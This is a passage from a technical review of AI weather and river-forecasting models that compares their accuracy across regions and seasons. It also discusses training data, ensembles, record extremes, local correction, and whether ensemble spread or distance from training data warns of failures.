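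Testing an AI model and a physical model at the same stations in Europe and Africa could separate the two causes. Suppose the physical model's temperature error is 2°C in Europe and 3°C in Africa. If the AI model's errors are 1.6°C and 2.4°C, its error is 20% lower in both places, and harder weather can account for the gap between regions. If they are 1.6°C and 2.9°C, its advantage shrinks from 20% in Europe to 3% in Africa, and something specific to the AI model is hurting its forecasts there. Comparing AI models only with one another can't separate the causes. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, found that skill differed by country, region and income in every AI model they tested, but harder weather could also produce those differences.

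The results so far rule out the simplest version of the training-data explanation, that AI models do well in rich countries but fall behind physical models in the tropics. Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026), in *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, compared AIFS with three physical models from September 2024 to November 2025. Three days ahead, AIFS explained 53% more of the variance in daily rainfall worldwide than the best of the three, the German model ICON. In the tropics it explained 232% more than the American model GEFS, so if GEFS explained 10% of the variance, AIFS would explain about 33%. But GEFS was the weakest of the three, and a comparison with ICON might give a smaller tropical figure. Explained variance is also a measure that, like others, ignores consistent over- or underestimates of rainfall.

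Nath and colleagues compared three Google models, GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physical ensemble only in Africa, after correcting all the forecasts in the same way towards rainfall estimates from satellites and gauges. For FGN and GraphCast, which they mapped in detail, the typical gain over the physical forecasts was about 5%. The gain was 7 to 10% in parts of eastern and southern Africa outside the June–September season, and 3 to 5% in the Congo Basin, where observations are especially sparse. The physical model did better in dry, high areas, probably because its finer grid represents mountains better.

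Some evidence also suggests that the AI advantage shrinks where data are poor. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a comparison in which AIFS improved most on ECMWF's physical model in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Wessel and colleagues found that some of the smallest AI gains in forecasting extreme heat were over Africa. So weather that is harder to predict probably explains much of the regional gap, and the training data may well explain some of the rest.

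Comparing AI and physical models can miss errors that come from the AI model's training data, though. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's physical model, so the AI and physical models may be wrong in the same way, and the AI model would then keep its advantage. A more direct experiment keeps the AI model and changes its training data. *Assessment of high-resolution physical and AI-based precipitation forecasts in the Ecuadorian Tropics* (Iza-Wong, Moldovan and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of AIFS trained on two other rainfall datasets, one from satellites and one that merges several sources. At 30 stations in Ecuador over two years, these versions had the lowest bias and highest skill of any model tested, and GraphCast had the lowest skill. Ecuador's weather was equally hard to predict for every model, so this is the clearest evidence here that the rainfall data used as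 the training target matters. The physical models were still more reliable for extreme rain.

### Rainfall models moved to another continent

If observed rainfall is a better target, modellers will want large amounts of detailed observations. Ground-based radar can supply these in the United States, Europe and East Asia, but it covers little of Africa or South America. In *RainAtlas*, Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained in one of the three well-covered regions works in the other two.

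Their models don't forecast. They perform downscaling, which means turning a coarse map into a detailed one, in this case from ERA5 on a 24 km grid to hourly rainfall on a 2 km grid. Each region supplied about 210,000 pairs of coarse and detailed maps. Most of the models generate several possible rain maps, which Lemaire and colleagues scored with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

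CRPS = average distance of the members from the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average absolute difference between the ensemble members and the outcome, minus half the average absolute difference between pairs of members. Lower scores are better. If two members forecast 2 mm and 4 mm and the outcome is 3 mm, the first average is 1 mm. The second, taken over all four pairings including each member with itself, is also 1 mm, so the CRPS is 0.5 mm. With a single member, the CRPS is the absolute error.

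The table gives the average increase in CRPS compared with training in the test region itself.

| Trained on | Tested on Europe | Tested on East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Europe | | 6.9% |
| East Asia | 12.6% | |
| United States and the other region | 5.4% | 2.1% |

Models trained on data from the United States transferred best, and adding a second region didn't help them. Lemaire and colleagues suggest this is because the American data come from a single large radar network and the country has the most varied climate of the three regions. When the United States was the test region, training on Europe and East Asia together worked better than training on either alone. One model's error in the spatial pattern of rain rose by 6.3% when it trained on Europe, 5.1% when it trained on East Asia, and 1.2% when it trained on both.

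A consistency model, which learns to turn random noise into a rain map in a single step, performed most steadily across regions. Nearly all its losses in new regions were below 5%. But in the region where it was trained, it exaggerated extreme rain, and a diffusion model, which removes the noise gradually, scored best overall. The consistency model's percentage losses were small but started from a lower score, so it isn't necessarily the better choice in a new region. The least steady generative method used one network to predict average rainfall and a second to add detail. Errors from the first network seem to carry over into the second.

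Lemaire and colleagues also oversampled wet areas in training because few randomly chosen maps have widespread rain. They did so in every experiment, so the results don't show whether oversampling helped with new regions.

These losses are much smaller than those in river forecasting, but the test is easier. All three regions are in the Northern Hemisphere, none is mainly tropical, and ERA5 draws on plenty of observations in each. A model moved to Central Africa would have to handle both different storms and a less reliable coarse map. Lemaire and colleagues advise against using such models for warnings without local validation.

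### Many forecasts from one trained model

Weather forecasters use "ensemble" to mean a set of possible futures, which differs somewhat from its use by the hydrologists who averaged LSTMs. If 20 of an ensemble's 50 members have more than 50 mm of rain tomorrow, the forecast probability of such rain is 40%. In ECMWF's physical ensemble, each member starts from a slightly different state of the atmosphere, and small random changes to the model's physics make the members differ further.

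GenCast produces all its ensemble members with a single trained network. Given the two previous states of the atmosphere, the network refines random noise step by step into a plausible state 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process from the new state. Different noise leads to a different plausible forecast, so a user can generate as many members as computing time allows.

An ensemble's members produce different forecasts, but they all use the same learned patterns of weather. If the ERA5 training data make a hill town 2°C too cold, the members might range from 19 to 27°C on a day when they should range from 21 to 29°C. Generating 1,000 members instead of 50 wouldn't correct this, because averaging leaves a shared bias unchanged.

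FGN is closer to the ensembles used for rivers, because it combines four separately trained networks and feeds random numbers into each. But all four were trained on the same reanalysis and ECMWF analyses, so they are likely to share the regional errors in that data too.

Ensembles are still useful in these regions. Nath and colleagues found that once they had corrected both models, GraphCast, which makes a single forecast, did about as well over Africa as FGN, which produces an ensemble. But FGN was significantly better at longer lead times, when small early errors have had time to grow and averaging the ensemble's forecasts can remove some of them.

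### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

Even an accurate reanalysis can lack any example of an event that happens later. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their place and calendar month. The 2020 cases included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

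GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times on ordinary days, but on record-breaking days HRES beat all three AI models at nearly every lead time. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap at each location. This resembles the ceiling on an LSTM's flood predictions. The pattern held in the tropics as well as further north. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so averaging their forecasts would probably help little.

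Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair. An AI model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, as the river models do on peak days, whereas HRES predicts one of those outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42°C and the record is 41°C. The AI model would predict the average, 40°C, and never forecast a record, while a single physical run would predict 42°C half the time.

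This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. On the days that do reach 42°C, the average forecast is 2°C off, for a squared error of 4. The single run is exactly right half the time and 4°C off the other half, for a mean squared error of 8. Without some other advantage, HRES should therefore have done worse on those days. Its finer grid may have given it one. In Wessel and colleagues' data, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's own, coarser ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a randomly chosen member would be warmer than that average about half the time.

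In their own test, they compared operational versions of two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN (which they call WeatherGen and WeatherNext2), with ECMWF's physical ensemble on record heat in 2022. They scored the forecast probabilities of a record with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2.

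Those figures use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles' three-day gains were much smaller, at 10% and 7%. About half of all heat records were hotter than every AI member, compared with 62 to 63% for the physical ensemble. The AI ensembles would therefore often have failed to warn of record heat at a particular station.

Zhang and colleagues found a real failure in AI models that make a single forecast, but it doesn't show that physical models beat AI in general. In Dumé (2026), *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, Zhang and Engelke said they expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble. Newer results suggest otherwise for heat, but the question remains open for cold, wind and rain.

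An AI model can sometimes predict an event unprecedented in one place because it has learned from similar weather elsewhere. A temperature that would break the record in London is ordinary in Seville, and the same network trains on data from both. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, possibly for this reason. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a snowstorm on the Gulf Coast of the United States in January 2025 that had no clear precedent in the training data. AIFS predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physical model. These cases show that AI models can predict events beyond the local record, but they are too few to establish how often such forecasts fail.

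### Correcting forecasts with local measurements

A forecaster with even one station can compare past forecasts with what it measured and adjust the next forecast. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tried this for wind speed at 9,246 stations around the world, with ensembles from AIFS and from ECMWF's physical model. Their simplest method fits four numbers, a, b, c and d, at each station:

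corrected centre = a + b² × ensemble average

corrected variance = c² + d² × ensemble variance

The corrected forecast is a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed can't be negative. At a sheltered station where the wind is usually half as strong as predicted, the fit might give a = 0 and b² = 0.5, which turns a forecast of 8 m/s into 4 m/s. The variance also needs correcting because the raw members were too close together.

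For surface wind, correcting the forecasts with a little local data made more difference than the choice of model. Before correction, both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a forecast made from the station's last 50 measurements. After correction, both did significantly better than that baseline up to 11 days ahead. The raw AIFS forecasts were about 4% worse than the physical ones, but after the simple correction the difference was small and mostly significant only for the first four days.

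The method used only the previous 60 days of forecasts and measurements. With only 30 days, it became unstable at long lead times. A newly installed station could collect 60 days of data within a season, far less than the decades of data used to train an AI weather model. But the test covered only September to November 2025, and rain is harder to correct than wind because heavy falls are rare in 60 days of data.

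In East Africa, scientists from the University of Oxford, the UN World Food Programme and the regional climate centre ICPAC are using a more elaborate version of the same idea. The African Academy of Sciences' *AI forecasting equips East Africa for extreme weather* describes how they train an AI model to adjust a conventional rainfall forecast so that it better matches observations. The region's forecasters don't need to run their own global model to do this.

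Correcting forecasts towards an analysis is less promising than correcting them towards station measurements. Wessel and colleagues used past analyses to adjust ECMWF's physical ensemble at every grid point. For record heat, this improved the Brier score by about 14% worldwide but only 2 to 3% over Africa. This may be because the analysis stays close to the physical model's forecast where observations are few, so comparing the two shows little of the model's error.

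The same limit applies to retraining an AI model for one region. *Towards Affordable Weather Forecasting in South Africa* reports that Aurora did worse over South Africa than over Europe and the United States. Most of South Africa lies outside the tropics, so tropical storms are a less convincing explanation there. The researchers added a small set of parameters to the smallest version of Aurora and trained them on ECMWF analyses for South Africa. The retrained model beat even the large original model on several weather variables. Because it was trained on analyses, it may have learned South African weather better, or it may only match ECMWF's analyses more closely. Testing its forecasts against observations from South African stations would distinguish the two.

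## Whether disagreement or distance from the training data gives warning

Some forecast errors can be found only by comparing forecasts with local measurements. In a region without measurements, a forecaster can still look for warning signs in the models and their inputs. Two possible signs are ensemble spread, which is how far the members of an ensemble disagree, and the distance between the new region's inputs and the training data. Either would be useful if it were large where forecasts fail and small where they succeed.

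### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often its forecasts are right. On days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. For a river, the true flow should fall inside the forecaster's 90% range nine times out of ten.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured calibration for networks that sort things into categories. They grouped the predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were correct:

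calibration error = Σ (group's share of predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It makes another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A low calibration error doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

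### Ensembles on altered data

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on photographs, news text and records of online advertisements, then tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and replaced some entries in the advertising records at random.

They compared several ways of expressing uncertainty, including a seed ensemble of ten networks and temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence until it is calibrated on data like the training data. These are the calibration errors across the altered versions of each dataset.

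| Data | | Single network | Single network, rescaled | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Photographs, ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

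On photographs, the ensemble's calibration error was about a third of the single network's. Five members gave most of the benefit. But every method's calibration, including the ensemble's, got worse as the alterations grew stronger.

Rescaling worked well on slightly altered photographs and much less well on heavily altered ones. Similarly, if a hydrologist widens an ensemble's range until it fits the gauged basins, the range may still be too narrow for an unfamiliar region.

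On the advertising data, the ensemble was somewhat more accurate but no better calibrated. This result matters for river forecasting because each input in that data is a list of 39 numbers and categories, which resembles a list of basin attributes more than a photograph does.

Ensembles can also be confidently wrong about classes that were absent from their training data. In a further test, networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then received sequences from those ten classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

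### Does the disagreement itself carry the warning?

An ensemble can be uncertain because its members disagree, or because each member is unsure. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which gives

uncertainty of the ensemble = spread + average uncertainty of the members

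Suppose one network gives a 90% chance of a flood and another gives 50%. Their uncertainties are 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18 and 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50, an average of 0.34. The ensemble's forecast is 70%, with an uncertainty of 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42. The spread is the difference between the ensemble's uncertainty and that average, 0.42 − 0.34 = 0.08.

Abe and colleagues tested 13 ensembles of five networks each. Overall, the members of an ensemble disagreed more about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, but almost all of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared images for which the individual networks had equal uncertainty. Disagreement therefore added hardly any information to a single network's own uncertainty.

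They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about the same accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones.

This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the width of their networks and found no improvement on heavily altered photographs. But Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that was as accurate as the ensemble, and widening a network doesn't guarantee that accuracy. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve accuracy, since training a single network to match one can be difficult.

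The results for rivers may differ in two ways. The networks in these experiments output probabilities, so each expresses some uncertainty of its own. Many river LSTMs predict only one flow for each day, in which case the spread may be the only sign of uncertainty available. (Google's flood model, which predicts a whole distribution, is an exception.)

The image and river results also differ in how mixing models affected accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble's accuracy on unfamiliar images was about what one would expect from its accuracy on familiar ones, even when they mixed different kinds of network. For rivers, adding δHBV to LSTMs improved accuracy more in withheld regions than at known basins. One likely reason is that δHBV has a built-in water balance, whereas the networks in the mixed image ensembles learned everything from the data.

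### Newer tests of spread

More recent tests suggest that disagreement among networks gives some warning but is unreliable. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) used the disagreement among three forecasting networks to detect invalid inputs. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid input produces more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

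In a toy problem, the networks received a point on a spiral and predicted the next ten positions along it. Points away from the spiral were invalid. The ensemble's disagreement scored only 0.69, and a threshold that accepted most valid points also accepted 89% of the invalid ones.

The ensemble did better when the task was forecasting temperature maps from the ERA5 reanalysis six hours ahead. The researchers made invalid inputs by adding artificial hot spots to cold regions, and the disagreement between members scored 0.86. The ensemble had only three members, and a larger one might have done better in both tests.

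A modeller could also try to make the members disagree more by using Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of these networks beat ordinary ensembles on measures for out-of-distribution data. Contrary to their expectations, large ordinary ensembles did better on familiar data. Making forecasts more cautious in new places may therefore make them worse in places the model already handles well.

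### Why the members can agree on a wrong answer

Ensemble members usually share their training data, so they can all learn the same misleading rule or lack the same variable, such as underground leakage.

Networks' predictions can also become more alike far from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unusual the test data were by training a small separate model to distinguish the test data from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a network trained on squared error is the average outcome in the training data.

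The reason lies in how a layer of a network works. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds learned constants. Training tunes the weights to patterns that occur in the training data, so an unfamiliar input tends to produce a weaker signal, which shrinks further from layer to layer. The constants remain the same. In a very simple case, the last step might be

predicted flow = 1.4 + 2h

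where h is the signal from the earlier layers. If a familiar wet basin gives h = 1.1, the prediction is 3.6 mm a day. If a strange basin gives h close to 0, the prediction is about 1.4 mm, whatever the weather there.

Suppose a forecaster has five such networks, all trained on basins with an average flow of 1.4 mm a day, and uses them in a familiar wet basin and an unfamiliar desert basin.

| Basin | Five predictions (mm a day) | Average | Spread | True flow | Error |
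|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, wet | 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, 3.9, 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.42 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar, desert | 1.35, 1.38, 1.40, 1.42, 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The five networks agree far more closely about the desert basin, but their average forecast there is 14 times the true flow. Anyone who judged accuracy by agreement would therefore trust the wrong forecast.

How often this happens with rivers is unknown. Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers with very large inputs, not LSTMs, and found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network. They don't claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. The AI weather model FourCastNet may be another example of it. In research cited by Tsakonas and colleagues, the model was trained without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above and predicted mild conditions when a Category 5 storm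 was approaching.

The drift can also be useful if the constant is a cautious answer. When Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a range as well as a central value, the range widened as inputs became stranger. They also trained networks to predict the score for each answer, with 1 point for a correct category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, the average score for naming any one is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that drifts towards these averages will therefore tend to decline on very unfamiliar images.

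### Measuring distance from the training data

Agreement among models says little about whether the training data contain anything like the new basin, but a modeller can check this directly. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a method for maps of soils, plants and similar quantities. It marks out an area of applicability, where the inputs are similar enough to the training data for the model's tested accuracy to hold. It works like this:

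1. Scale each input by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that millimetres of rain and degrees of slope become comparable.
2. Multiply each scaled input by its importance to the model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that input's values at random.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training point, using the scaled and weighted inputs.
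4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Compute the same index for every training point, but measure to the nearest point that was in a different group when the model was tested by withholding groups (cross-validation). Leave out unusually high values and use the highest remaining one as the threshold.

A new place is outside the area of applicability if its index is above the threshold.

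For example, suppose a river model has two inputs, yearly rainfall and slope. Rainfall has a standard deviation of 300 mm and an importance of 3, while slope has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and an importance of 1. A new basin has 400 mm of rain and a slope of 12 degrees, and the nearest training basin has 700 mm and 10 degrees. The weighted differences are 3 × 300/300 = 3 for rainfall and 1 × 2/5 = 0.4 for slope, so the distance between the basins is √(3² + 0.4²) = 3.03. If the average distance between training basins is 3.8, the index is 3.03/3.8 = 0.80.

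The method sets the threshold at the highest index among the training basins after discarding outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. Suppose a quarter of the training basins have an index below 0.10 and a quarter have one above 0.26. The method then discards values above 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.50. If the highest remaining value is 0.48, that is the threshold, and the new basin is well outside the area of applicability. Nearly all of its distance comes from being so dry.

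### How well the distance predicted errors

To test the method, Meyer and Pebesma simulated 972 mapping tasks in Europe. They computed an artificial outcome from real climate data, so they knew the correct value everywhere. They then trained random forests on 25 to 100 sampled places. The error was on average about the same as the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability, and much larger outside it.

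In one task they examined closely, the outcome ranged from 0 to 1 and cross-validation gave a typical error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, or 0.62 when the inputs were not weighted by importance. Disagreement among the forest's 500 trees formed a very different pattern on the map, which did not match the errors.

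Using decision trees puts ensemble spread at a disadvantage in this comparison. A decision tree can't continue a trend, so if all other inputs are equal, it predicts the same value for every basin drier than its driest training example as it does for that example. The trees' disagreement therefore stays the same however much drier the basin gets. An ensemble of LSTMs needn't behave this way. Meyer and Pebesma recommend reporting spread as well as distance, because spread can reveal places within the area of applicability where training data are sparse.

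Distance was much less useful for ranking places inside the area by their error. The index explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error there.

The area of applicability also depends on how the modeller tests the model. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Withholding points at random gave an estimated error of 0.019 and a small area, in which the true error was 0.022. Withholding whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area, in which the true error was 0.046. A river modeller can likewise expect a smaller area and a better accuracy score from a random holdout than from withholding whole regions, and it would be a mistake to apply that better score to the larger area.

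### Objections to the method

One weakness Meyer and Pebesma list is that their method uses only the nearest training point, so a single odd basin in the training data can make a whole class of basins look familiar. Schumacher (2024) addresses this with local point density, which counts how many training points are close enough to bring the new place inside the area of applicability. A desert basin with one similar training basin would get a count of 1, and a forested basin might get 40.

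The distance also changes if the modeller replaces an input with its logarithm. For example, a basin of 1,000 km² is much closer in size to one of 10 km² than to one of 10,000 km², but on a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, it is closer to the larger one. A random forest makes essentially the same predictions with either scale, but its area of applicability can change a lot.

The importance weights are another difficulty, since different ways of measuring importance give different areas. The weights also come from the training data, so if glaciers hardly affect the training basins, glacier cover will get a low weight, and a basin fed mostly by a glacier may look close to an ordinary mountain basin. Meyer and Pebesma suggest that experts could set the weights instead, which might help in such cases.

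A forecast far from the training data can still be good, because the learned relation may happen to hold there, and being close to the data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions. They also point out that their simulations were favourable, because the inputs determined the outcome almost completely. In real tasks, more of the error comes from things the inputs don't describe, so distance should predict the error less well.

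### Climate models and the seasons

A much larger test used emulators, which are neural networks that replace part of a climate model. They predict the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the model's grid. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of emulator on one season at a time, in each of four regions and with three random seeds, for a total of 336 models. They tested each model on the other three seasons in its region, which made 1,008 tests.

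They measured the shift between two seasons by the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between the groups − average distance within group 1 − average distance within group 2

If one group contains the values 0 and 2 and the other contains 3 and 5, the average distance between them is 3. The average distance within each group is 1, counting each value's distance to itself, so the energy distance is 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. Two identical groups have an energy distance of 0.

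Some seasons are harder to predict than others. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's error by the error of the same kind of model trained on the test season. If a winter-trained model has an error of 3 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5. Comparisons between weather forecasts for Africa and Europe often lack such a correction.

The error ratio generally rose with the distance between the seasons. The correlation between distance and the logarithm of the ratio was 0.45 to 0.57 in the four regions and 0.34 to 0.54 for the seven kinds of emulator. It was only 0.21 for models trained on September–November.

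Given these correlations, distance predicts the average loss of accuracy over many models reasonably well, but it predicts the loss for any one model poorly. A correlation of 0.5 means that distance accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the loss.

The exceptions were sunlight and heat radiation at the surface. Models trained on December–February or June–August predicted these better in March–May than in September–November, even though March–May was further from the training data. The energy distance counted every input, but radiation depends mainly on a few. One of these is air temperature, which was closer to its December–February values in March–May than in September–November. Weighting inputs by importance, as Meyer and Pebesma do, might have reduced this problem.

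Models trained on September–November even predicted changes in cloud water in June–August better than models trained on June–August did, because their training data covered nearly the whole June–August range and extended beyond it. Unlike the distance to the nearest training point, the energy distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether a model is moving from varied conditions to narrower ones or the reverse.

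Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also compared ways to reduce the loss of accuracy in new seasons. A simple physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least, but it was the least accurate in the training season. They then trained separate networks for clear and cloudy skies, giving each only the inputs that matter under those conditions. This version lost less accuracy than the other networks and predicted better than the physical formula in the training season. As with δHBV, limiting how the inputs could affect the prediction helped the model stay accurate outside its training data.

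All of these tests used data from one simulated climate, which follows the same physical rules in every season, so they test input shift. A rise in error with distance in these tests therefore doesn't show that distance would reveal a missing process.

### Forecasting models that flag strange inputs

A modeller can train the forecasting model itself to flag suspect inputs instead of checking them separately. Tsakonas and colleagues did this with flow matching, a method in which a network moves random noise along a path until it becomes a forecast. An ordinary flow-matching model produces a smooth path and a plausible forecast for almost any input, even an impossible one.

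Their version, Diverging Flows, also trains on inputs the researchers altered to make them invalid. It learns to follow nearly straight paths for valid inputs and strongly bent ones for invalid inputs. The warning score is how far the path strays from a straight line between its start and end. They used valid examples to set a threshold that would wrongly reject about 5% of valid inputs.

| Warning sign | Detection score, spiral | Detection score, hot spots in temperature maps |
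|---|---|---|
| Path of an ordinary model | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement among three ordinary models | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Path of Diverging Flows | 0.998 | 0.991 |

With the threshold in place, only 1.6% of the maps with hot spots passed as valid. Temperature forecasts for valid maps were about as accurate as an ordinary model's, and computing time rose by less than 1%. The ensemble of three had the lowest forecast error but was worse at giving warning.

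An artificial hot spot in a cold region is much easier to recognise than a real place with unusual weather. Data from an ungauged region would be physically possible but different from the training data, and the model might treat them as valid. Testing the model on a whole withheld region would show whether the path bends most where the forecasts are worst.

### When the inputs look familiar

Neither distance nor disagreement can reveal relationship shift if the new basin's inputs match those of a training basin. For example, the two basins described earlier have identical attributes and weather, but one sits on watertight rock and the other loses 150 mm of water a year underground. The training data contain many watertight basins like these but no leaking ones.

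| | Watertight basin | Leaking basin |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity index | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five predictions (mm a year) | 390, 395, 400, 405, 410 | 390, 395, 400, 405, 410 |
| Spread | 7 | 7 |
| True flow | 400 | 250 |
| Error of the average | 0 | 150 |

Ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data are the same for the two basins because the forecaster computes both from the inputs and the trained models, which don't differ between the basins. A larger ensemble, a better measure of distance or a model like Diverging Flows wouldn't help, and neither would a classifier that predicts reliability from basin attributes, which Google's researchers tried for floods. Mixing LSTMs with δHBV increases the spread, but would do so equally in both basins.

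AI weather models have a similar problem in regions with few stations. Their training data cover the whole world, so ordinary weather over the Ethiopian highlands won't be far from those data, and models trained on the same flawed reanalysis can predict nearly the same wrong temperature. A thermometer would reveal the error within a season, and a year or two of flow measurements would probably reveal the one in the leaking basin.
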